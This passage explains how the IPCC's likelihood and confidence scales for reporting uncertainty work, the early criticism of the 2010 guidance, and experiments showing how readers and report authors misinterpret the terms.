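The arithmetic can also fail when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose nobody knows what will happen to rainfall in some region, and the authors express this by calling an increase "about as likely as not". They know just as little about a decrease or no change, so they use the same phrase for all three. Three outcomes at the phrase's minimum of 33% each just fit into 100%. If the authors then split the increase into a small one and a large one, without learning anything new, they have four outcomes whose probabilities add up to at least 132%, which is impossible.

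### Criteria A to F

The last part of the guidance has six criteria for findings about a variable, meaning a quantity such as rainfall or crop yield, or the change in it. They descend from the ladder that Kandlikar and colleagues had proposed, and run from the least precise kind of knowledge to the most precise:

- **A. The variable is ambiguous, or scientists understand or measure it poorly.** Authors give no confidence level. They publish their ratings of evidence and agreement and explain what governs the variable. If it could go either way, they describe what would push it in each direction.
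- **B. Authors know the direction of a change but not its size.** They give a confidence level if possible, and explain why they do not expect the opposite change.
- **C. They know the order of magnitude.** They give a confidence level if possible and state their assumptions. If the result depends heavily on one assumption, they also rate their confidence in that assumption.
- **D. They can give a range.** They attach a likelihood or probability to the range if possible, and otherwise only a confidence level. They explain what sets the outer limits and, where appropriate, how probable values outside the range are.
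- **E. They can give a probability for an event or a range of outcomes.** They assign a likelihood, for which their confidence should be high or very high. They also consider the probabilities of the other outcomes, including extreme ones.
- **F. They can give a full probability distribution, or a set of them.** They show it as a graph or as percentiles, quantify the extremes as far as possible and explain the method. Confidence should again be high or very high.

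Under criterion B, a team that knows only the direction of a change can still write "high confidence", as it could in 2005, but the phrase no longer stands for a number.

Criterion D is the loosest of the six. Authors can use it to assign a likelihood to a range, but unlike E and F, it includes no statement of how confident they should be. A range for future sea-level rise could fall under D or E, since E also covers "a range of outcomes". A team with middling evidence could more easily call its range "likely" under D.

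Criterion F permits a "set of distributions", so if two respectable methods produce different probability curves, authors can publish both without averaging them. This is the only place in the guidance where authors can report a set of probabilities, which some philosophers recommend for the unexamined coin. But authors can do this only when their confidence is already high, which is when they need the option least.

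### One finding, worked through

Suppose a chapter team wants to report that autumn floods on the Arne, an invented river, will be more frequent in 2050 than today.

The team first has to make this claim precise enough that it could be proved false. It defines a flood as a flow above a certain level, names the periods it is comparing and specifies an emissions scenario.

In a hypothetical case with strong evidence, sixty years of gauge records show more floods on the river in recent decades. Warmer air carries more moisture, which is a good physical explanation that specialists accept. Eight research groups have each built a separate model and run it five times, and floods increase in 38 of the 40 runs. The team rates this as robust evidence and high agreement, and assigns high confidence to the finding.

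The team can also consider a probability. An increase appears in 38 of 40 runs, or 95%, which would justify "very likely". But all eight models simplify snowmelt in the same way, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Before the discussion, each member writes down an estimate, and these range from 80 to 92%. Since most members would not defend 90%, the team settles on "likely". This falls under criterion E, so the published sentence is "autumn floods on the Arne will likely become more frequent by 2050 under this scenario", with no confidence level. The team records the 95%, the snowmelt problem and the reason for the lower rating in the traceable account.

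The team must also consider extreme outcomes. Floods become three times as frequent in two of the 40 runs (5%). Because of the same doubt about snow, the team rates this outcome "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely". It has thus moved both ratings towards the middle of the scale to account for structural uncertainty.

A tripling of flood frequency would still matter a great deal to people downstream, and the rules let the team report its consequences. If one finding depends on another, authors should rate them separately. The team can have high confidence that the town's embankments would fail if floods became three times as frequent, even though it considers a tripling unlikely.

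In another hypothetical case, the evidence is weak. The gauges are only ten years old, and both existing studies used the same model. Heavier rain would cause more floods and thinner snow would cause fewer, and specialists disagree about which effect will be larger. Floods increase in five of ten model runs.

The runs show only what a single model does, and a different model might produce an increase nine times out of ten. The team therefore does not report five out of ten as "about as likely as not". It rates the finding as limited evidence and low agreement, which places it under criterion A. It publishes those two ratings and explains how rain and snow have opposing effects, but assigns no confidence level or likelihood.

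A few years later, new studies might persuade most specialists that rain matters more than snow, while their estimates of the increase in flood frequency still range from 5% to a tripling. The team could then rate the evidence as medium and the agreement as high, and write under criterion B that floods will become more frequent, with "medium confidence". Readers would then know the expected direction of change, but not its probability.

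### The drafters' reasons

The 2011 article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Climatic Change*. Its eight authors, who included heads of all three Working Groups, had all helped to write the guidance. No report had used the new rules yet, so they were describing how they hoped the rules would work.

The main reason for removing the numbers from the confidence scale was to let all three Working Groups use it, even for subjects where authors can judge the research but cannot calculate a probability. Working Group III had avoided both numerical scales in 2007 because of that limitation.

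Economists, for example, cannot easily discard bad models by testing them against history, because they do not agree on which facts about past growth a model should reproduce. Mastrandrea and colleagues proposed that IPCC authors look at studies that run several models on the same problem. If models with different structures all show that stricter climate targets cost more, authors can report high agreement on the direction without giving a probability. The drafters admitted that this approach is limited because all the models may leave out the same process.

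The 2010 guidance note also dropped the word "hierarchy", which the IPCC had used for the criteria in 2005. The right level of precision depends on the evidence, which differs between disciplines, so a chapter that stays at criterion B is not necessarily worse than one that reaches F.

Finally, the drafters wanted authors to say more about improbable but severe outcomes. Risk depends on the severity of an outcome as well as its probability, so an author who reports only the most probable outcome leaves out much of what a government needs for planning.

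They expected the framework to make the three groups' findings consistent. Critics later complained that authors had applied it inconsistently in the next report (Janzwood, 2020, *Confident, likely, or both?*).

### Early objections

The same issue of the journal contained a good deal of criticism. *Climatic Change special issue on uncertainty guidance for the IPCC* (Curry, 2011) lists the papers, which came from the guidance's drafters, other IPCC authors and long-standing critics. The guidance had been final for months, so none of the papers could change it.

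Roger Jones, an IPCC author, found the new version simpler and easier to use, but thought it suited the natural sciences much better than the social sciences. He separated complex risks from "tame" ones, where people agree on what would count as harm and on how to calculate the odds. Climate change is a complex risk because people also disagree about whether the remedies would do more harm than the problem. More certainty about the science does little to settle that dispute.

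Jones also objected to the grid itself. It counts theory as a kind of evidence, although scientists normally use evidence to test a theory. It also treats disagreement as a weakness, which is reasonable in physics, where researchers usually converge on one explanation. But social scientists often start from different assumptions and may never converge. When they don't, the reasons for their disagreement are more useful to a government than a rating of "low agreement". Jones preferred the labels from 2000, which included "competing explanations".

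The drafters had partly anticipated this by asking authors to decide early where a chapter should describe a range of views, and to set out rival explanations in the traceable account. But a minister who reads only the summary will see "low agreement" without the reasons for it, so Jones's objection still holds for the readers who matter most to the IPCC.

Judith Curry, a climate scientist and critic of the IPCC, argued more broadly that the IPCC oversimplified uncertainty and was overconfident as a result. She thought its authors took too little account of ignorance. She also thought the search for consensus reinforced itself, because each expert who joined was responding partly to the other experts and not only to the evidence. She wanted IPCC authors to develop the cases for rival hypotheses side by side. She also favoured methods that divide the support for a claim into three parts: evidence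 for it, evidence against it, and a remainder that nobody can assign to either side, which would be the whole amount for the unexamined coin.

Most of this criticism was aimed at the 2007 report and the guidance before 2010, and the new rules addressed some of it. Authors now had to judge the quality of evidence as well as its amount, and criterion A let them report that they knew very little. The drafters also suggested that authors write down their own estimates before talking to each other, which is a direct remedy for the effect Curry described. The rules did not require anyone to argue for a rival hypothesis.

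Curry's main example was less convincing. She believed that the IPCC had neglected natural variability when it attributed recent warming to human activity. Evidence since then has strengthened the IPCC's conclusion, but a team can reach the right conclusion about the climate with a poor procedure for judging uncertainty. In a less patient reply on the website Skeptical Science, *Mythic Reasoning about Climate Uncertainty*, muoncounter (2011) placed Curry among the "climate myth-makers" and accused her of wandering from climate science into semantics and psychology.

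Rachael Jonassen and Roger Pielke Jr. took a more statistical approach, collecting all 2,744 findings in the three 2007 reports. Their results supported the InterAcademy Council's complaints about vagueness and inconsistency. Working Group I had attached likelihoods to 360 findings, and Jonassen and Pielke calculated that, by the IPCC's own standards, about 100 of them (28%) would eventually be overturned. Pielke (2011) put the figure in the headline of *How Many Findings of the IPCC AR4 WG I are Incorrect?*, but added that it meant "nothing too interesting", since any assessment reflects what scientists know at the time.

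The principle is sound, because if the IPCC calls a hundred outcomes "likely" and every one of them happens, it has been too cautious. But the figure of 28% is more exact than the scale allows. "Likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%, so anywhere from 0 to 34 of a hundred such findings could be expected to fail. "Overturned" is also a strong word for an outcome that the IPCC had said might not happen, since one failure doesn't by itself show that the stated likelihood was wrong.

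The expected number of failed findings is the sum of their individual chances of failure, whether or not the findings are connected. Connected findings tend to fail together, but the average stays the same. Jonassen and Pielke noted that the number would be higher if the findings were not independent, but this is true only in some cases, such as when authors worked out one probability by assuming that another finding was true. Suppose a drought has a 70% chance, and a harvest has a 70% chance of failing if the drought comes but otherwise will not fail. The overall chance of a failed harvest is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so a summary that calls it "likely" is wrong. The 2010 rule about rating such findings separately is meant to prevent this mistake, but it does not cover how authors should combine the ratings afterwards. Jonassen and Pielke wanted strict rules for that.

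They also recommended that an independent group track the IPCC's findings over time and record what became of them. The 2010 guidance includes nothing similar.

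## How readers interpret the terms: experiments since 2009

The definitions in the 2010 guidance only help if readers apply them. Readers can misread a likelihood word, for instance by taking "very likely" to mean 70%, or they can confuse likelihood with confidence. Psychologists have tested how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries interpret the likelihood words, but they have hardly studied whether readers confuse the two scales.

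### Misreading the likelihood words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment with 223 volunteers recruited around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, including one in which it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would keep becoming more frequent. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences, and "more likely than not" in one. For each sentence, volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

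Some volunteers saw only the sentences, and others could click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. Across these two groups, the median best estimate for "very likely" was 86%, slightly below the IPCC's threshold of 90%. Estimates were further from the IPCC's definitions at the low end of the scale. The median for "very unlikely", which means less than 10%, was 33%, the same as for "unlikely".

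The medians also don't show how much the volunteers differed. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Among those without the table, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's definition, and 5% did so for "very unlikely". Many volunteers put some of the terms in the wrong order, for example by giving an "unlikely" event a lower probability than a "very unlikely" one.

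Double negatives in the test sentences could have contributed to the misreading of the low-probability terms, but they are probably not the main explanation, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to get three for each term, and one now said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have given a very high probability.

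Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, repeated the test on a nationally representative sample of Americans because the earlier participants came from a university town. Respondents' answers again fell closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They also varied with respondents' ideology and views on climate change, whereas the Illinois experiment had shown no consistent pattern of that kind.

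In the largest test, in 2014, Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised the results for an IPCC meeting on communication. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of the four main terms. In every sample, they interpreted the terms as less extreme than the IPCC authors had intended.

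One group saw the sentences as they appear in IPCC reports, with a link to the table of definitions. Only 27% of this group's estimates matched the definitions. The rate was 19% for "very likely" and 16% for "very unlikely", compared with 37 to 38% for the two milder terms. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found in *Verbal probabilities* that participants clicked the link only one time in eight.

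### How bad the misreading is

Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported figures from Budescu's research that sounded even worse, with the public's mean estimate at 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". If every reader interpreted the phrases this way, they would be only 21 percentage points apart, and the IPCC's vocabulary would be of little use.

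But the mean can be 62% even if the typical reader doesn't think "very likely" means 62%. Suppose 70 out of 100 readers answer 85%, while the other 30 doubt the claim and answer 10%. The mean is then about 62%, though nobody answered close to that. Most of these readers understood the phrase fairly well, and the rest reported how likely they thought the claim was instead of what the phrase meant. The mean for "very likely" is especially easy to pull down this way because there is little room above 90% for errors in the other direction.

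Budescu thinks something similar happened in the multi-country study. In a 2014 interview with Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net, he said the researchers had taken care to stress that they were not asking for opinions, but that some participants may have been unable to suppress their own beliefs about the climate.

The share of estimates that match the definitions has the opposite weakness, because it counts an answer of 88% for "very likely" as a failure, just like an answer of 20%. Yet a government that read "very likely" as 88% would rarely make a bad decision because of it. The evidence that readers place the terms closer to 50% than the definitions do is very strong, since it comes from every country tested. The size of a typical reader's error is less clear. The medians from Illinois suggest only a small error for "very likely" but a large one for "very unlikely",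 the term that matters more for planning around rare disasters.

### Testing the two scales together

The most direct evidence on conflation comes from people who write IPCC reports. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues emailed a survey in 2018 to experts working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports. The survey drew 346 people, but many skipped questions and nearly half did not state their discipline.

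Most of those who answered knew the guidance on confidence, though fewer said that they followed it regularly:

| Discipline | Familiar or very familiar with the guidance | Follow it always or very frequently |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 64% | 50% |

The physical scientists' lead is less certain than the percentage suggests. The researchers' chart of these results shows only 16 answers from that group, so 87% is about 14 people. The overall pattern still fits Roger Jones's complaint that the guidance suits the natural sciences better. One respondent described social scientists as "being shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines", and another asked how likely it was that mainstream economics "is right about things".

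In the survey, Kause and colleagues also tested how experts turn evidence and agreement into a confidence level, using seven of the nine combinations on the IPCC's grid. Confidence rose with both ratings, but slightly more with evidence than with agreement, and agreement made more difference when the evidence was robust. Kause and colleagues suggest that evidence may have counted for more because the guidance describes in some detail how to judge it and says less about agreement.

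Under the guidance, authors who find limited evidence and low agreement should publish those two ratings without a confidence level. Only 12% of the experts surveyed declined to give one. The survey's five-point scale may have encouraged them to choose a level, but the options also included "I would not use a confidence statement."

In the next task, which tested for conflation, each expert saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired once with "high confidence" and once with "medium confidence", and gave the probability range that best represented each pairing. They did this first for the bare phrases and then for full IPCC sentences, including one in which a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century was "very unlikely" (high confidence).

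If the scales were separate in readers' minds, the confidence rating would make no difference to the probability. It did make a difference. With "medium confidence", both ends of the experts' ranges moved towards 50%, and the ranges became about 3.4 percentage points wider on average. The share of ranges that fell within the IPCC's definition dropped by more than half:

| Phrase | Ranges within the IPCC's definition |
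|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

A small shift in answers can produce a large drop in the second column. An expert who answers "66 to 85%" for the first phrase passes, but one who answers "62 to 85%" for the second fails. Kause and colleagues remark that the wider ranges were less accurate, and contrast this with the argument that a wider range is more likely to contain the true climate value. Both can be true because the survey measured accuracy by whether a range fit inside a fixed band, and a wider range is less likely to fit.

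Because the survey did not include "likely" without a confidence rating, it can't show whether "medium confidence" moves probability estimates towards the middle or "high confidence" moves them away from it. The comparison between bare phrases and full sentences is also hard to use, because the article's abstract and results section contradict each other on which produced wider ranges.

### Is it a mistake to discount "likely (medium confidence)"?

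Under the IPCC's rules, authors are supposed to allow for weaknesses in their models before they choose the word "likely", so a reader who discounts the word because of those weaknesses is counting them twice.

The experts may have had good reason not to assume that authors follow this rule, since author teams in 2007 differed over whether to adjust their likelihoods for doubts about the models. A sensible reader would discount a likelihood that came straight from the models.

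Suppose a reader thinks that an analysis with "medium confidence" has a 70% chance of being sound, and would put the odds at 50% without it. If the analysis gives a probability of 80%, the reader should end up at

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

which still counts as "likely". If the analysis gives 5%, the same reasoning leads to

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%

which is well outside the definition of "very unlikely". With a 90% chance that the analysis is sound, the second figure would be 9.5%, just inside it. A careful reader could therefore produce the pattern that Kause and colleagues found without any confusion about the terms.

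The weak point in this defence is its starting point of 50%. That is reasonable for a bare phrase, because the reader knows nothing about the event, but less reasonable for the collapse of an ocean current. Someone who put the chance of collapse at 10% before seeing the analysis should end up at 6.5%, still within "very unlikely". Discounting makes sense only if the reader moves back towards what they would otherwise have believed, which for a rare event is usually much lower than 50%.

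The wider ranges are easier to defend. Weak evidence is consistent with more probabilities, as with the unexamined coin, and an expert who widens the range for a "medium confidence" finding is expressing that. The IPCC's definitions don't allow this, however, because they give every "likely" the same range.

It is also odd to mark these respondents wrong, because they help to write the reports. If they think "likely (medium confidence)" means a lower probability than "likely (high confidence)", some of them presumably use it that way. A delegate who reads the phrase as a lower probability may then understand what its writers meant, even though both are breaking the rules. The survey is strong evidence that the official definitions don't fully describe what the phrases mean to the people who use them, but weaker evidence that those people reason badly.

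### Confidence that readers infer for themselves

Even without a confidence rating, readers draw conclusions about how much scientists know, for example from the width of a range. IPCC authors can make a finding more probable by widening its range, because the true value is then more likely to fall inside it. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, tested whether widening the range also makes the finding sound more certain.

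In the first five of their six experiments, the researchers asked 923 students and online workers in Britain, Norway and the United States to compare forecasts from different teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and another 2.2 to 5.4°C. The wider range contains the narrower one, so it must be right whenever the narrower one is. But only about 40% of participants chose the wider forecast as more likely or more certain to be correct, and about 25% chose the narrower one. A clear majority chose the wider forecast as the one that conveyed more uncertainty.

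It is reasonable to associate a narrower forecast with greater certainty, because someone who knows more about Oslo's weather can give a narrower forecast for tomorrow. A forecast of "between -35 and +35°C" is nearly certain to be right but tells a visitor nothing useful. Løhre and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of certainty: how likely a forecast is to be correct, and how much the forecaster seems to know. In the sixth experiment, they explained both views to 105 students in Oslo, who rated the one based on the forecaster's knowledge as more intuitive. The difference was a modest 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and it was no smaller among students with better numeracy.

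These two meanings are close to the IPCC's likelihood and confidence. Readers therefore have some sense of the difference between the scales, but they may take a wide range as a sign of low confidence when report authors widened it so that they could write "very likely". Participants in these experiments saw no probability terms. Løhre and colleagues cite a later experiment in which most people rated a wide range with a stated 90% probability as more certain than a narrow one with 50%, so stating the probability can correct the impression.

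The choice of likelihood word can also affect whether readers think scientists disagree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. They compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability", which readers interpret as roughly the same probability. In one experiment with 481 British residents, the average estimate was 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 48% of those who read that a scientist had called a temperature rise "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

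This matters for the IPCC because agreement is half of its confidence rating. In a later experiment, 802 people read one of four versions of an IPCC statement about warming of 3°C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it:

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 |
|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| "It is likely" that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 |
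| "A small probability" that warming will reach 3°C | 59 |
| "A 10–33% probability" that warming will reach 3°C | 62 |

None of the four statements included how many scientists agreed. Participants inferred that from the likelihood wording alone. In some of the other experiments, participants also thought that "unlikely" forecasts were based on weaker evidence.

Juanchich and colleagues explain the result by how people use the words in conversation. "Unlikely" draws attention to reasons why something will not happen, and people often say it to contradict somebody else. A reader may therefore assume there is disagreement behind an "unlikely" forecast when there is none. The effect depended on the forecast. In one experiment, it was much smaller for rainfall than for temperature. In another, it disappeared for temperature under high emissions, where the forecasts already exceeded what participants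 expected.

### Who has been tested for conflation

Almost all the direct evidence that readers conflate the IPCC's two scales comes from the 2018 survey of IPCC authors. Løhre's and Juanchich's experiments show that members of the public infer one kind of information from the other, but no participant had to interpret a phrase like "medium confidence". As of 2026, there appears to be no comparable experiment on how the public, journalists or government delegates read the IPCC's confidence terms. Kause and colleagues called for one on the public.

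For those groups, there is only anecdotal evidence. When Working Group II published its summary in March 2014, the science writer Jon Turney discussed one of its sentences about tipping points in Future Earth's *Medium confusion*. The first half said that the warming needed to trigger them was uncertain, and the second half said that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature. Turney could not tell whether the "medium confidence" at the end applied to both halves or only to the second. This problem differs from conflation because it concerns which claim a rating applies to, rather than what the rating means. He also thought that "high confidence" after a general statement often seemed to add no more than "we think that".

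James Painter, who had written a book on how journalists report climate risk, told Turney that probabilities were easier to grasp than confidence levels, but that readers needed both. He said policymakers given only a low probability might decide they needn't worry, but might pay more attention if they also read that scientists had high confidence in the severity of the consequences. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody had tested it.

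N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft the 2014 summary on mitigation, was more optimistic about the IPCC's wording. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and that none had "raised any serious objection". This is weak evidence, because people who use probability words generally assume that everyone else understands them the same way, a mistake that Budescu's team calls an "illusion of communication". Delegates with different numbers in mind would have had no reason to object.

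### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tested several ways of making readers' interpretations match the IPCC's. Some of the figures below measure best estimates and others measure whole ranges, so the rows are not directly comparable:

| Remedy | Participants | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the IPCC's table | Illinois volunteers | Ranges within the definition | 6% | 14% |
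| Numbers beside the words | Illinois volunteers | Best estimates within the definition | 47% | 59% |
| Numbers beside the words | 24 countries | Estimates within the definition | 27% | 40% |
| Narrower numbers instead of the IPCC's full ranges | Illinois volunteers | Ranges within the definition | 22% | 39% |
| New definitions based on ordinary usage | Australia and UK | Estimates within the definition | 26% | about 40% |

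The evidence is strongest for printing numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In the multi-country study, this roughly doubled how often readers' interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions of the two extreme terms, to 37% for "very likely" and 32% for "very unlikely". Matches for the milder terms rose less, to between 43% and 48%. Interpretations also differed less between languages. In the American survey, the format helped people regardless of their politics or their views on the environment. Wintle and colleagues found a similar benefit with the US intelligence community's terms.

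Even so, most estimates in the multi-country study fell outside a definition printed in the same sentence. Personal beliefs may explain part of this, and so may the IPCC's overlapping ranges, because few people would guess that "likely" includes 99%. For "very unlikely", putting numbers in the text lowered the median in Illinois from 33% to 17%, a large improvement but still above the IPCC's upper limit of 10%.

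The IPCC has followed only part of this advice. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, a post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World by one of Budescu's co-authors, credits the 2009 experiment with influencing the IPCC's revised guidance. But that guidance did not require numbers beside each term. Some journalists added the numbers themselves. According to Mother Jones, the New York Times and the Washington Post gave the percentage when they reported in 2013 that human influence on the climate was "extremely likely", while an ABC News report did not.

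Another approach is to redefine the terms to match how readers understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017). They used Americans' everyday understanding of the four terms to set new boundaries between them, then checked the result against the Australian and British answers from the multi-country study. The new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were wider and less extreme than the IPCC's.

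Some of the gain is automatic, because more answers fall inside a wider range. If "very likely" were defined as anything from 0 to 100%, every answer would fit the definition, but the term would give readers no information. Starting "very likely" well below 90% would also leave authors with a weaker term for well-supported findings.

Budescu and colleagues also proposed adjusting the numerical range to the evidence for each finding, so that one might be "likely (66–85%)" and a better-understood one "likely (80–90%)". Volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, although their best estimates matched the definitions no more often. Together with Løhre's results, this suggests that a range could convey some of what the confidence scale is meant to convey, because readers already take a narrow range as a sign of knowledge. Ranges would not help authors who can't give a probability,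 as often happens in Working Groups II and III.

For low probabilities, Juanchich and colleagues recommend "a small probability" over "unlikely". In their experiment on 3°C of warming, this wording raised participants' estimates of how many scientists agreed by 17 out of 100, but did not make them more concerned about the warming. They also describe an earlier experiment in which players of a computer game were more likely to evacuate when told that a landslide had "a small probability" than when told it was "unlikely". They note that "unlikely" suits claims that readers can safely dismiss, such as the idea that current climate change is natural.

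All of these remedies concern the likelihood words. Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for readers conflating likelihood with confidence. Authors cannot print numbers beside "medium confidence", because the IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence scale in 2010. They could state whether a likelihood already allows for the doubts behind its confidence rating, so that readers know whether to discount it, but nobody has measured whether readers would understand this.

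## How IPCC authors have used the scales, 2013 to 2026

The 2010 rules covered the Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 and 2014, three special reports in 2018 and 2019, and the Sixth Assessment Report, which the IPCC completed in March 2023. The IPCC chose not to revise the rules between the two main reports, to keep the reports consistent. Authors therefore used the same definitions for more than a decade, and researchers have been able to check how they applied them.

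### More confidence terms, fewer likelihoods

In *Unleashing expert judgment in assessment* (2017), Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in each Working Group's summary for policymakers and chapter executive summaries, in both the 2007 report and the Fifth Assessment Report. The number of terms per report rose, and confidence terms took a larger share in all three groups, including Working Group III, which had avoided the confidence scale in 2007. Removing the numbers from that scale therefore had the effect its drafters wanted. Working Group I still used likelihood terms more than the other two groups, and Working Group II still relied mostly on confidence terms.

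Mach and colleagues attributed IPCC authors' choice of scale partly to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences".

Janzwood extended the count to the three special reports, which mixed authors from all three Working Groups. Working Group II supplied the largest number each time. In the summaries for policymakers, confidence terms had almost replaced the others:

| Special report | Confidence terms | Evidence and agreement terms |
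|---|---|---|
| Warming of 1.5°C (2018) | 79.4% | 0% |
| Land (2019) | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| Ocean and ice (2019) | 98.5% | 0.5% |

Janzwood puts likelihood terms at 6.4% of the uncertainty terms in the 2018 summary. The shares for that summary add up to only about 86%, so the exact figures need some caution, but the trend is clear. Uncertainty terms also became much more frequent, rising from an average of 4.3 per page in 2007 to about 11 per page in the two summaries from 2019.

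One chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms in the 2018 report, and 42% of the report's authors with Working Group I experience worked on it. This fits the idea that physical scientists carry over the habit of using the likelihood scale. But they also tend to work on the chapters with the most model results, so these counts do not show whether habit or subject matter explains the pattern.

Low ratings were fairly common in the main text of the special reports but rare in the executive summaries and summaries for policymakers. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments wanted firm conclusions. One imagined delegates replying to a list of low-confidence findings: "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know."

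That request is reasonable from someone who has to make a decision soon, but it keeps poorly understood risks out of the summaries, as Kandlikar and colleagues feared in 2005.

Authors also combined findings when moving them from chapters to the summary. Two claims, each with its own rating, might become one broader claim with a single rating. Interviewees said this was common, and one said that their team took care to keep a "line of sight" back to the evidence. Jonassen and Pielke had asked in 2011 for rules on combining ratings. Some arithmetic exists for combining likelihoods, but there is none for combining "high confidence" with "medium confidence", so each team had to make a new judgement.

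### What authors thought the scales meant

In 2019, Janzwood interviewed twelve authors from four chapters of the land and ocean reports and two IPCC Bureau members who helped to train and support authors. Only two of the fourteen had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the scientists who use likelihood terms most. Nearly all the interviewees thought the scheme was reasonably good in principle, but they applied it in different ways.

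IPCC authors first had to decide which sentences needed a rating. "Where is the boundary between 'established fact' and 'very high confidence'?" one author asked. A lead author strongly encouraged another to end every section with a rated sentence. Some teams wrote their sections without ratings and added them once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. Janzwood objects to this because judging how well the research supports a claim is the main purpose of an assessment. A rating added at the end can easily become a label for a conclusion the team has already settled on.

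Authors also differed in how they derived confidence from evidence and agreement. Most used the grid in the guidance as a conversion table, although Mastrandrea and colleagues had not provided one. For example, they converted both "medium evidence, medium agreement" and "limited evidence, high agreement" to "medium confidence". Some converted every combination that seemed clear and kept separate evidence and agreement ratings for awkward cases such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". Others kept the separate ratings throughout the chapter and converted them only for the summaries.

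Two interviewees thought that ratings of evidence and agreement described the literature, whereas a confidence level meant the authors were "owning" the conclusion. Janzwood is not convinced, because an author who calls evidence "robust" has also made a judgement and is responsible for it. But a reader who finds "robust evidence, medium agreement" in a chapter cannot tell whether the team could not state a confidence level, preferred more detail or did not want to stand behind the claim.

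Interviewees disagreed more fundamentally about how likelihood relates to confidence. The summary of the ocean report, for example, states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely decreased for all months of the year" since 1979. One interviewee considered "very likely" to be the authors' own final judgement, and said that it and "very high confidence" represent "similar levels of trust". Most interviewees leaned towards the view that "very likely" reports the result of a statistical analysis, and that the authors still have to judge whether to believe the analysis.

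The 2010 guidance points to the first view, but most of the people Janzwood interviewed seem to have used the second, under which a reader is right to discount a "likely (medium confidence)" finding. Fourteen interviews are too few to establish how common the second view is among hundreds of authors, but they are enough to show that readers cannot assume an author followed the guidance.

Interviewees who distrusted a model disagreed on how to report its results. Some wanted to give both a likelihood term and a confidence term, but one thought this would mostly confuse people, including the authors who had to write it. The glacier team in the ocean report had a consistent set of model runs and could have calculated likelihoods, but its models for the next hundred years were fairly simple, so it gave "medium confidence" instead. A member of the team admitted that they had not done this consistently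 and were not sure whether they should.

The scales also caused trouble because their terms are ordinary English words. The land report states that large shifts in land use and crops "will likely be necessary" to sustain production, with no sign that anyone had estimated a probability. One author described having to write "it is expected that" instead of "likely" when drafting. Similarly, in its corrections to Working Group I's chapter on climate sensitivity, the IPCC (2021) changed "more confident" to "strengthened", noting that the previous report had also given high confidence.

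The authors blamed lack of time more than anything else. Most of them wrote in the evenings and on weekends, and special reports have shorter deadlines than the main ones. One said the special reports showed "the implementation of the guidelines under pressure". Several wanted practice exercises with examples from their own chapters, or an outsider to check the wording at the end.

### Two ways to repair the scheme

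Janzwood proposed keeping the scales and settling what they mean. The IPCC would tell authors that a likelihood is the output of a particular analysis and always implies high confidence in the quality of that analysis. If their confidence in the model was only medium or low, they would not use a likelihood. They would also rate their confidence in the finding separately, since a good analysis is only one piece of evidence. Each chapter team would choose its own rules for turning evidence and agreement into confidence ratings, publish them and stick to them.

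This would give authors clearer instructions, but readers would have to distinguish confidence in the analysis from confidence in the finding, and only the second would appear in print. The experts surveyed by Kause and colleagues already struggled with a single kind of confidence.

Mach and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme that would abolish the confidence scale and replace the separate ratings of evidence and agreement with five levels of "scientific understanding". Authors would then have one scale for how well something is understood and another for how probable it is. Three of the four researchers behind the proposal had helped write the 2010 guidance, including its confidence scale.

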